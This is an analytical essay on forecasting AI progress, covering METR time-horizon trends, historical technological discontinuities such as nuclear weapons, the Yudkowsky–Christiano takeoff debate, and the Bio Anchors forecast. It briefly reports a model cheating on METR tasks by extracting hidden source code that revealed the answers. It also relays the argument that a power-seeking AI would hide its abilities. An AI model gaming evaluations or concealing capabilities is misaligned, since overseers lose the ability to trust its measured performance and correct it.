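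*AI 2027* defends faster-than-exponential growth on conceptual grounds. An AI system that could do every task at least as well as a person, however long the task, would have an infinite horizon, which ordinary exponential growth never reaches. The paper also argues that going from one-month to two-month tasks may require fewer new skills than going from one-day to two-day tasks. These are reasonable arguments that doublings would get faster at some point on the way to such a system, but they do not show that this had already begun in 2025 or that each doubling would take 10 percent less time than the last.

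People could also check the curve's forecast within months. In a discussion on *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a reader pointed out that the faster-than-exponential line on a graph from *AI 2027* reached an 80 percent horizon of four hours at the end of 2025, whereas GPT-5 had just reached 25 minutes. Later results supported the reader's doubt. METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.5 was 42 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached only about 70 minutes in 2026.

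But *AI 2027* also forecast how much AI would speed up AI research, and that speed-up may be arriving earlier than predicted. Zvi puts the speed-up at Anthropic several months ahead of the scenario's timeline in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The same forecast can therefore err in opposite directions on different measures.

### When the tests run out

A model's time horizon becomes harder to measure as it approaches the length of the longest test tasks. METR's January 2026 suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more and none longer than 30 hours. People had completed only five of those 31 under timed conditions, and the lengths of the rest were estimated. METR found that about 80 percent of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length.

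The upper end of a success curve depends on the tasks a model fails. If the model solves nearly all the long tasks, a horizon of 20 hours and one of 100 hours fit the results almost equally well. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the interval for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon as 5 to 66 hours.

The estimate also becomes sensitive to results that should not matter. METR replaced all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with successes. This made the model's record strictly better, but its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on very easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve and moved its 50 percent point towards longer tasks. Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public reduced the horizon to about 7 hours, almost entirely because this removed the model's high scores on a handful of research-engineering tasks.

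In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A forecaster who saw only the chart might have concluded that the trend had ended, when the test had reached the limit of what it could measure reliably. If METR had kept the same tasks and reported the share that models solved, the scores would have levelled off near 100 percent however capable the models became.

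Cheating made the problem worse. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Its measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts.

METR replaced the chart in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported results from a new set of evaluations. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take people about a work week, and that this horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

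If a work week is 40 hours, this result is about eleven times the ceiling implied by Ge and colleagues' simple S-curve. It is also much closer to the 49 hours forecast from models since 2024 than to the forecast from the whole record. The 49-hour forecast drops to about 39 if METR's correction lowered the starting value by the full 20 percent. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks again, but there was no sign of a plateau, at least on this kind of work.

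The new evaluations also include work that a computer can't easily mark. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Exponential progress on tasks with checkable answers may therefore be a poor guide to progress in research that depends on judgement.

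### What knowledge of the mechanism adds

Since curve-fitting can't settle the question, a forecaster can ask what has been driving the growth and whether it can continue. One likely source of the recent gains is reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding successful attempts. It works best where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics.

*METR Time Horizons*, a post about the January update, calculated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on computation. Suppose reinforcement learning uses 1 percent of a company's training computation. The company can increase that amount tenfold with little effect on its total budget, but once the share reaches 50 percent, it can at most double the amount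 without a larger budget. The rapid increase is therefore a one-time gain, like the switch to parallel reading in DNA sequencing, and this limit is a better reason to expect slower growth than the shape of the curve. METR's November figures show at most a slight slowdown so far.

Arguments from mechanism can also lead forecasters to expect progress too soon. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) reviewed arguments that rapidly expanding reinforcement learning might produce an eight-hour horizon by then. GPT-5 reached a little over two hours. Progress had been faster than in earlier years, but there had been no very large jump. A model passed eight hours six months later, so the arguments were wrong mainly about timing.

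The computation used for training is still growing, as the previous section described, so a shortage of it is not yet a reason to expect a plateau soon. Growth could even speed up if AI models help researchers build better models, because each generation could then shorten the wait for the next.

METR spent 11 weeks investigating this at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that scores on an index of many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the change. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to AI assistance. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that number, so outsiders can check the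 evidence for acceleration more easily than the evidence for its cause.

The evidence for acceleration depends partly on models that the public can't use. Zvi writes that the public models alone could fit a single upward step at Claude Mythos followed by growth at the old rate. Adding Anthropic's unreleased models makes a steeper line more plausible. A single step would bring all later milestones forward by the same amount, while a steeper line would bring distant milestones forward by more than near ones. Even a steeper line isn't evidence of a curve that reaches infinity unless its slope keeps increasing.

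Companies' records of their own work show slower progress than METR's tests. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. METR's formula, applied to the midpoints of those two groups, gives a 50 percent horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 13 minutes in October, a doubling every five months. This is still rapid growth, but the horizon is far shorter than the work week in METR's results.

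The same calculation gives an 80 percent horizon of about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October. Two groups of tasks are too few for a precise estimate, and the 80 percent figures require extending the curve to much shorter tasks. But they are consistent with Naam's finding in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's 80 percent horizon on real work grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. Naam takes this as evidence that the famous charts overstate future growth. OpenAI's data support him for work that must be reliable, but they show no plateau in the longer tasks that its agents complete about half the time.

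## Sudden advances that no trend shows

An exponential and an S-curve both imply that next year's progress will be much like this year's. But a forecaster who understands how a technology works may have reason to expect a discontinuity, a single advance worth many years of progress at the previous rate, even when past data show no sign of one.

The atomic bomb is the standard example. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, reports in *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020) that explosives went from about half as strong as TNT, weight for weight, to about twice as strong over roughly a thousand years, or one doubling every 500 years. A forecaster who extended this trend in 1938 would have predicted a gain of about 1 percent by 1945. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki that year was about 4,500 times as strong as TNT.

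### What physicists worked out in advance

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction. A neutron carries no electric charge, so an atomic nucleus does not repel it. If some element gave off two neutrons for every one it absorbed, the reaction could spread through a large enough lump and release a great deal of energy.

Szilard did not know of any such element. His 1934 patent application relied on reactions in beryllium and carbon and on a two-neutron particle that nobody had detected, and it did not describe a bomb. Scientists who ignored him were reasonable, because his mechanism was useful only if the right material existed. In late 1938, chemists in Berlin discovered that uranium nuclei can split, a process called fission. Physicists soon found that each fission released more than one neutron on average.

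Whether a lump of uranium explodes depends on k, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. If k is below 1, a single fission leads to 1/(1 − k) fissions in total, which is 10 for a k of 0.9 and 100 for a k of 0.99. If k is above 1, the number grows exponentially until the lump blows itself apart. Neutrons appear throughout the lump but escape only through its surface, so a bigger lump loses a smaller share of them and has a higher k, which reaches 1 at the critical size.

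There were good arguments that an atomic bomb would not work. More than 99 percent of natural uranium is uranium-238, which absorbs too many neutrons for fast neutrons to sustain a chain reaction. A reaction with slow neutrons would take so long that the uranium would burst its container after releasing about as much energy as an ordinary explosive.

Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, found a way round both problems in the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*. In nearly pure uranium-235, the rare form of uranium, a fast neutron would hit another nucleus within about 3 billionths of a second. If each fission caused two more, about 80 generations would split a whole kilogram in a fifth of a millionth of a second. Much of the energy would therefore be released before the metal could fly apart. Frisch and Peierls calculated a critical mass of 600 grams and suggested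 a bomb of about 1 kilogram. They estimated that a 5-kilogram bomb would equal several thousand tons of dynamite, and that a 1-kilogram bomb would be about one five-hundredth as powerful. They thought a factory would need about 100,000 separating tubes to produce 100 grams of uranium-235 a day.

*Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024) concludes that the memorandum's estimate of the critical mass of uranium-235 was far too low but its analysis was fundamentally sound. Frisch and Peierls assumed too high a value for how readily fast neutrons split uranium-235, which nobody had yet measured. Their critical radius was too small by a factor of about four, which made the mass too small by a factor of about eighty. The true critical mass of a bare sphere is about 50 kilograms. Their imagined factory would have needed 500 days to make that much, instead of ten days to make one kilogram.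 They were still right that a critical size existed and that a bomb above it would be enormously powerful.

Physicists could also use a trend once they knew what to plot. In late 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago built the first reactor by stacking layers of graphite and uranium, and measured the neutrons as the pile grew. Fermi used these measurements to predict which layer would make the pile critical, whereas a graph of useful power would have shown nothing until the end.

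### How large the jump was

A uranium-235 atom releases about 200 million electronvolts when it splits, about 20 million times the roughly 10 electronvolts that a TNT molecule of similar weight releases when it explodes. The Nagasaki bomb fell far short of this ratio because most of its weight was not nuclear fuel and most of the fuel did not split. By 1960 the best bombs were 5 million times as strong as the same weight of TNT, according to *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015).

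AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the jump from nuclear weapons at about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. The estimate is still more than 3,000 years if we assume linear progress or leave out early gunpowder.

Grace argues that the jump came mainly from the gap between chemical and nuclear energy, with no other energy source in between, and that the critical mass explains very little of it. Scientists discovered fission less than seven years before the first nuclear explosion. Even if they had built weak bombs at first and improved them steadily over those years, each year would have brought about a thousand years of progress.

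On cost, there was no clear jump at all. The table uses AI Impacts' estimates in 2014 dollars.

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| Early atomic bombs, cost of building one more | $16,800 |
| Early atomic bombs, including development | $111,000 |

The comparison is rough because the 1920 prices cover only the chemicals, while the others cover whole weapons. In *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, Christiano compares the cost per death. He estimates that the bombs produced during the war, including their development, cost about as much per death as firebombing, and that nuclear weapons were about ten times cheaper by 1950. A commenter objected that both measures miss what had changed for military planners, since a single aircraft could now destroy a city. Others pointed out that early bombers were easy to shoot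 down and that the United States had few bombs until about 1950. Nuclear weapons were therefore a jump of thousands of years of progress in energy per kilogram, but a fairly ordinary improvement in cost.

Spending on nuclear weapons also jumped. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* suggests that this may have been because people could already see the discontinuity coming. Spending a little each year makes little sense for a project that clearly needs an enormous sum. A feasibility analysis can therefore help cause the trend break it predicts.

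### How common such jumps are

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) is the largest attempt to find other cases. It collected suggested examples of sudden progress, such as the cotton gin, and looked for metrics with usable historical data. It then compared each new value in a series with the value the previous trend predicted. If a quantity was 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, a new value of 800 represents 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. Because that progress took only five years, it counts as a 95-year discontinuity.

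They called a jump large if it was worth at least 100 years of progress, and robust if they judged that it clearly departed from a well-defined trend. Among 38 trends, they found 88 jumps worth at least ten years of progress. Of these, 39 were large, but only 14 were both large and robust. Ten events produced those 14 jumps.

| Event | Metric | Years of previous progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
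| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| *Great Eastern* steamship, 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge span | over 100 |
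| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per kilogram | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| YBCO superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Several of these advances mattered less than their size suggests. The first telegraph cable took 16 hours to carry 98 words, so a ship was faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. The *Great Eastern* lost money for years. Its size is also a discontinuity only if the earlier trend is treated as linear or exponential. The size of British warships had been growing faster than exponentially, and the jump shrinks from 400 years to between 11 and 13 if the trend curve continues that acceleration.

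A forecaster could have used mechanics to predict the missile's jump in speed. Ignoring air resistance and the Earth's curvature, a missile launched at 45 degrees covers a distance R at an average ground speed of √(gR/2), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. To cross 2,600 kilometres of ocean, it has to average about 13,000 kilometres an hour. A slower missile falls into the sea and sets no record, so the first one to get across had to be more than ten times as fast as the aeroplanes of the day. Grace notes that anyone tracking the rising speed of rockets could have seen this coming. The transatlantic record gave no sign of it, just as it had not shown aeroplanes improving until one could fly the whole way.

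Physicists thought a 1957 theory ruled out superconductors above about 30 kelvin, but YBCO worked above 90. Progress then sped up from 0.4 to 5.7 kelvin a year. Of the 38 trends, 15 changed speed sharply at some point, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. A forecaster who sees a jump should probably expect faster progress after it, although Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking.

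Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 percent, had at least one large, robust jump. The researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to have jumped, so they describe their figures as a loose upper bound on the rate for technology in general. The forecaster Nuño Sempere used a less selective sample in *a prior for technological discontinuities*. He counted big discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies and guessed that a third of them would count as large and robust. This gives 4 in 50, or 8 percent, which he thought might still be too high.

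Both figures include jumps from any time in a technology's recorded history, so the chance of one in a particular decade is much lower. On average, the trends AI Impacts studied had one large, robust jump per thousand years. That average includes long stretches of ancient history with poor data, so it probably understates the modern rate. The jumps also accounted for 14 percent of all progress in an average trend, which is too much for a forecaster to ignore.

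Jumps were more common in product features, such as the size of a ship or the firing rate of a gun, than in the things people cared about most. Product features averaged 4.6 jumps of at least ten years' progress per trend, compared with 0.7 for the other metrics. The two AI trends in the study, chess ratings and errors in image recognition, had none.

### The Yudkowsky–Christiano debate

People have long argued about whether AI will advance like explosives or like most other technologies. Hanson, who doubted that Drexler's nanotechnology would arrive suddenly, debated the question with Yudkowsky on a blog in 2008. Hanson expected AI to transform the economy over decades, as the Industrial Revolution did, with many inventions building on one another. Yudkowsky thought that once researchers had built roughly human-like AI, more computing power and the AI's own research would take it far beyond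 human ability in anywhere from hours to a few years.

Hanson also expected the first such AIs to be computer copies of human brains, which now looks unlikely. Christiano revived the case for gradual progress in a 2018 essay, and he and Yudkowsky argued about it at length in 2021. Alexander summarises their exchange in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (Astral Codex Ten).

Christiano's main prediction is that world output will complete a doubling in some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Output now takes about 25 years to double. He would be right if growth in successive years were 3, 10, 25, 50 and 100 percent, because output would more than double over the first four years. Growth of 3, 3, 3, 10 and 100 percent would prove him wrong. He put the chance of such a sudden jump at about one in three.

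His reason is competition. When something is valuable, many people try to make it, and a slightly worse version is usually easier to make and nearly as useful, so somebody will build and sell the worse version first. He applies the same argument to AI research, and expects that before any AI is excellent at improving AI, a mediocre one will already be speeding up that work.

Yudkowsky replied that a small difference in design can make a huge difference in effect. Chimpanzees share most of our brain design but have less than a tenth of our effect on the world. An hour before the Chicago pile became critical, it was almost critical but useless as a source of power. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their first powered aeroplane, but none was a powered aeroplane that flew 80 percent slower. He accepted that historians could always find something that had risen smoothly before a great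 invention, but nobody could have used a metric chosen afterwards to predict the invention. Alexander illustrates how a steady trend can have sudden effects by imagining an AI whose IQ triples every year. The rise from 5 to 15 leads to a paper in a minor journal, and the rise from 66 to 200 transforms society.

Yudkowsky also thought world output was the wrong thing to watch, because he expected it to grow at ordinary rates until AI killed everyone. Regulators can keep self-driving cars off the road for years after the cars work, and an AI that planned to seize power would have a reason to hide its abilities until it could succeed.

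Christiano answered the chimpanzee argument by pointing out that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or toolmaking, so easy improvements in those abilities could go unused for millions of years. AI companies want useful machines and will adopt such improvements as soon as they find them. Yudkowsky granted part of this but insisted that the human case shows what is possible, since a modest change to an ape's brain produced an animal that could eventually build nuclear reactors. The human case does show that such a jump is possible, but it is weak evidence of how likely one is when thousands of engineers are searching for it. Alexander ended up agreeing with Christiano that the analogy should not count for much.

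A reader who took Yudkowsky's side suggested that a small group might discover a new technique and leap ahead of everyone else. Christiano replied that the same argument would apply to solar panels, rockets, semiconductors or any other valuable goal, so history should be full of such leaps, but it is not. The reader objected that people did invent each of these technologies at some point. Christiano responded that a new technology usually starts out worse than the old one and attracts investment while it catches up, so observers can see the gap closing.

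This is his best argument, and AI Impacts' results mostly support it, but it depends on what counts as a field. Many people worked on flight in the 1890s, mostly on balloons and airships, but few worked on aeroplanes. Go is also a difficult case for him, even though few people had invested in it. He estimates that DeepMind's programs ended up about ten years ahead of the previous trend, which is roughly AI Impacts' threshold for a discontinuity.

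Christiano accepts that nuclear weapons were an exception. Physics offers only a few kinds of stored energy, with huge gaps between them, so before anyone built a bomb, physicists had a strong argument for a jump. He doesn't think anyone has an equally strong argument about AI. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah also doubted a jump in AI, lowering Sempere's 12 in 50, or 24 percent, to perhaps 5 percent for AI. He argued that AI has nothing like the new physics behind the bomb, that researchers have spent sixty years finding the easy gains, and that the predicted jump has to come at one particular point, near human ability.

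Yudkowsky proposes basing the missing argument on general intelligence, which he regards as different in kind from the narrower skills of 2021's AI systems. If he is right, the historical rate of jumps is weak evidence about AI. But he had no measurements comparable to those Frisch and Peierls could start from, which gave the energy of fission and the number of neutrons it released. His case for a threshold is therefore much closer to Szilard's position in 1934 than to theirs in 1940.

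### AI progress since 2021

AI has improved very quickly since the debate, mostly without large jumps on measures that people named in advance. METR first published its time-horizon trend in early 2025, and later models have stayed near or somewhat above it. AI's contribution to AI research also grew gradually, from completing lines of code to running whole experiments. Christiano's view predicted both patterns, but they are also consistent with Yudkowsky's, because he too expected gradual progress before the threshold.

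The two men did find one forecast on which they differed. After the debate, Christiano gave AI an 8 percent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16 percent. In July 2025 both Google DeepMind and OpenAI announced gold-medal scores. Because Yudkowsky's probability was at least twice Christiano's, a reader who had trusted the two equally should now favour him by about two to one on questions of this sort. The result is much weaker evidence for a threshold, because a smooth trend steeper than Christiano expected would also have produced it.

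The main prediction is still untested, because world output is growing at about 3 percent a year and would have to grow at 19 percent to double in four years. If growth stayed at 19 percent for four years while people still did much of the world's research, Christiano would have been right. If AI systems could do nearly all research while growth remained close to 3 percent, a sudden change would be much more likely. But slow regulators could also keep growth low for a while, so output alone may not settle the question in time to be useful.

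A sudden jump on a metric chosen beforehand would be earlier evidence for Yudkowsky's view, especially if a small group achieved it without a large increase in spending. AI Impacts measures jumps in years of progress, but for AI, the size of the jump as a multiple is more informative. If time horizons double every four months, the ten-year threshold for a moderate discontinuity is 30 doublings, or a factor of about a billion. A model that suddenly raised the horizon a thousandfold would be only 3.3 years ahead of the trend and would not count as even a moderate discontinuity. The jump from chemical explosives to the Nagasaki bomb, a factor of more than 2,000, would equal less than four years of progress at that rate.

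Researchers could also try to measure the AI equivalent of k, the amount of further improvement that each improvement in AI makes possible. METR's attempt to estimate how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic is a step towards this. If such estimates rose steadily over several model generations, forecasters could extend them towards a threshold, as Fermi did in Chicago. If one new model raised the estimate several times over, without a matching increase in computation or staff, Yudkowsky's side would have the kind of evidence it lacked in 2021.

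## How the Bio Anchors forecast combined the two

Fermi could predict when his pile would become critical because physicists knew that k had to reach 1. AI forecasters have tried something similar with computation. They estimate how much computation it would take to train a system with some important ability, extend the trend in how much developers can use, and predict that the system will arrive when the trend reaches that estimate. The best-known forecast of this kind, Bio Anchors, came out in 2020 and put the date around 2050.

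### A requirement and a supply

Suppose a technology requires an amount R of something, developers can now supply S, and the supply grows by a factor g every year. The supply reaches the requirement after

years = log(R/S) / log(g)

This is the earlier headroom calculation with a requirement in place of a physical limit. R comes from analysing the technology and g from a measured trend. As before, a rough R is often good enough when supply grows fast, but a mistake in g compounds over the whole wait. For example, supply that triples every year closes a millionfold gap in 13 years, while supply that doubles every year takes 20.

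According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the roboticist Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and the AI researcher Shane Legg pioneered this method for AI. They assumed human-level AI would require as many operations per second as a human brain performs. In 1988 Moravec predicted human-level AI by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. In about 2000, Kurzweil and Legg each predicted the late 2020s.

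A computer as fast as the brain could run a brain-sized model, but training the model takes far more computation than running it. By one of the lower estimates in the Bio Anchors report, the same computer would need about 30 million years to train it.

### Estimating the requirement

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, set out the forecast in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020). TAI, or transformative AI, is AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with the algorithms of 2020. Nobody had built one, so she took her starting points, or anchors, from biology.

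Three of her six anchors start from the size of the brain. Her central estimate was that a brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second. She assumed that a transformative model would need ten times as much, because 2020's designs seemed less sophisticated. From the proportions of existing networks, she estimated that it would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The computation needed for training is then

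training FLOP = F × H × K × P^0.8

where F is the computation per second of the model's experience and P is the number of parameters. H is the effective horizon, the seconds of experience the model needs for each useful piece of feedback. K × P^0.8 is the number of pieces of feedback it needs, which Cotra extrapolated from existing models. A model ten times as large costs ten times as much to run and needs 6.3 times as much feedback, so training it takes 63 times as much computation.

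The effective horizon was Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty. A model learning to write grammatical English can get feedback after every word, but one learning to acquire new skills over several months might get feedback only after months. She considered anything from one second to several years plausible. A year has about 30 million seconds, so her central estimates range from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP.

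| Anchor | What sets the requirement | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation a human brain performs while growing up | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback within seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-sized model with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback within hours or days | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback after months or years | 15% |
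| Evolution | Computation in all animal brains over evolutionary history | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | 10% |

For the evolution anchor, Cotra estimated that our ancestors' brains together performed about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP every second. Over some 600 million years, that comes to roughly 10⁴¹ FLOP. (Alexander has since given the figure as 10⁴⁵, which doesn't fit her estimate.)

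She also reasoned that if a cheap training run were enough to produce transformative AI, some company would probably have done it already. She therefore ruled out anything below 10²³ FLOP, which is what DeepMind had used to train its StarCraft program AlphaStar for about $1 million. She also reduced the probability of anything below 10²⁷ FLOP. Together, these changes removed about 30 percent of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10 percent of the short-horizon anchor's. She assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century if even the evolution anchor was too low.

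Cotra set the weights by judgement. She said that someone could reasonably assign a 25 percent chance to needing more compute than the evolution anchor estimates. She considered the long-horizon anchor a cautious default, but gave the medium-horizon anchor twice as much weight because developers might find ways to give models feedback sooner.

### Estimating the supply

Cotra combined trends in spending, the price of computation and the efficiency of algorithms. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares Cotra's figures with those of superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) in a 2022 tournament.

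| Input or result | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion by 2025 | $35 million by 2024 |
| Spending doubles every | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Price of computation halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Computation needed for the same result halves every | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| Chance that enough computation is available by 2050 | 46% | 20% |
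| Median date for transformative AI | 2050 | about 2090 |

The dates in the superforecasters' column come from putting their inputs into Cotra's model, and the superforecasters did not endorse them. Hadshar notes that their forecast for the largest run was already wrong by 2023, even though they made it two years after Cotra made hers. They expected algorithms to improve faster than Cotra expected, but the tournament had asked only about image recognition.

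Alexander's 2022 review, *Biological Anchors*, gives the report's results as a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100. In August 2022, Cotra moved her own median to 2040.

In 2023 Tom Davidson extended the model for Open Philanthropy. He measured progress in effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the gain from better software. One FLOP with 2025 software, for example, might be worth ten with 2020 software. He also assumed that AI would speed up research on chips and algorithms before it could do every job. In his central estimate, developers would need 10,000 times as much effective compute to go from AI that could automate 20 percent of the economy's tasks to AI that could automate them all. Including AI's effect on research moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

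### What Cotra got wrong

In his February 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander asked why the forecast now looked about twenty years too late. He relied on John Crox's comparison of Davidson's inputs with Epoch AI's data. By Alexander's account, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. They expected algorithms to become 30 percent more efficient each year, but the measured gain was 200 percent.

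Alexander puts the gap between 2020's models and transformative AI at about twelve orders of magnitude, a factor of a trillion. The table shows how long closing that gap would take if one or both of the errors were corrected. The forecast for physical computation is the 3.6-fold total divided by the 1.3-fold gain from algorithms.

| Growth in physical computation | Yearly gain from algorithms | Years to gain a factor of a trillion |
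|---|---|---|
| Forecast (2.8×) | Forecast (1.3×) | 22 |
| Measured (3.6×) | Forecast (1.3×) | 18 |
| Forecast (2.8×) | Measured (3×) | 13 |
| Measured (3.6×) | Measured (3×) | 12 |

Most of the error therefore came from algorithms. Cotra's forecasts of spending and chip prices, which look bolder, were fairly accurate.

The 3.6-fold forecast is probably too high. At that rate, effective compute would grow a trillion-fold in 22 years, reaching that level in 2042, a decade before the report's median. Cotra's inputs imply growth of only 2.1- to 2.5-fold a year after 2025, and Crox put Davidson's original rate at about 2.5. At 2.5-fold a year, trillion-fold growth from 2020 would take 30 years, until 2050. The supply forecast was therefore even further off than Alexander's comparison suggests.

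### Why the image data misled

Cotra's main source on algorithms was a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown. They measured how much computation image-recognition networks needed to match the accuracy AlexNet reached in 2012. By 2019, the best network needed 44 times less than AlexNet had. The requirement had halved about every 16 months, so efficiency had grown by 68 percent a year.

Cotra then lowered this rate. She argued that large groups of researchers could work directly on a simple test like image recognition, while nobody could yet measure progress towards a transformative model, which might also need advances in several areas at once. These were sensible reasons, but the adjustment went in the wrong direction. On a logarithmic scale, it accounts for nearly a third of the gap between her 30 percent and the measured 200 percent, and the image data account for the rest.

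Alexander's explanation is that researchers had already found most of the easy improvements for AlexNet's level of performance, while the most advanced models still had plenty of room to improve. Later work found that the measured speed of progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks. The fixed performance target may have mattered more than the subject. Epoch AI's 2022 estimate for image recognition, which Hadshar cites, was that the compute required halved every nine months, a 2.5-fold gain each year.

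The estimate of algorithmic progress turned out to matter most, but Cotra had spent the least time on it. She had warned readers that it was her weakest input: "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends."

### How fast algorithms improve now

By late 2025, estimates for language models were around 3 to 3.5-fold a year. They agree more closely than the evidence justifies, because they rest on few data points and similar methods. Researchers have to combine results from different tests, and they can't easily separate the effects of better algorithms from those of better training data.

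The gain can also depend on the size of the model. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, beats older designs at large scale but does worse than some of them at small scale. Researchers who compared only small models would miss an advance that made the largest ones possible. Effective compute uses a single multiplier, which can't describe such a gain at every scale. Some refinements also help one family of models but don't carry over to the next.

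Crox's cautious scenario assumes a gain of 1.5-fold a year, and he thought that reinforcement learning might have raised the gain to 10-fold or more. If physical computation grows 3.6-fold a year, a trillion-fold increase takes 16 years at the low rate, 12 at the usual estimate and 8 at the high one. This range is much narrower than the one from Cotra's anchors, but still wide enough to matter to anyone planning for the early 2030s.

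### The requirement changed too

Alexander writes that Davidson's model gives 2030 when Crox enters Epoch AI's numbers. But Crox also lowered the compute requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, using 2022 algorithms. He assumed that late-2024 AI models could do about 2.5 percent of AI research tasks, and used Davidson's estimate that going from 1 to 100 percent takes a millionfold increase in effective compute.

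| Change to Davidson's model | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| None | about 2040 |
| Faster growth in supply | late 2034 |
| Lower requirement | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

Crox's scenarios allow for a slowdown in spending, and their average date was 2030. The faster growth is based on data, but the 2.5 percent is his rough guess, and he thought anything from 1 to 10 percent was plausible. Alexander is right that the supply trend did not hold. But he overstates his case when he claims that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close to today's, since updating all the growth rates brings Davidson's date only to 2034.

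### Criticisms and replies

Yudkowsky attacked the whole method in an essay subtitled "The Trick That Never Works". He distrusted the anchors and expected a new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant. *Bio Anchors*, a repost of Alexander's 2022 review, paraphrases him as predicting that two years before the end of the world, someone will publish another biological estimate that puts human-level AI 30 years away. In the same paraphrase, the report's defenders reply that their method would also have given about 2050 if they had used it in earlier years.

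In the retrospective, Alexander argues that no such new approach has appeared. Developers have improved AI mostly by adding computation, as Cotra assumed. The only important change he sees since her report came around 2024, when models began to use much more computation while answering. He does give Yudkowsky credit for arguing that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, people would probably find better ones first, so the true date was likely to be earlier either way.

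One critic replied that the 2024 change was exactly what Yudkowsky had warned about. Each earlier generation of OpenAI's GPT models had used about 100 times as much training computation as the one before, but GPT-5 used at most about 10 times as much as GPT-4 and was still a large advance. Someone else answered that computation spent on answers soon costs more than hiring people, so this gain can't continue for long. The critic argues more convincingly that training computation alone no longer tracks ability as well as it did. But the change probably sped up progress by only a couple of years, so it can't explain most of a twenty-year error.

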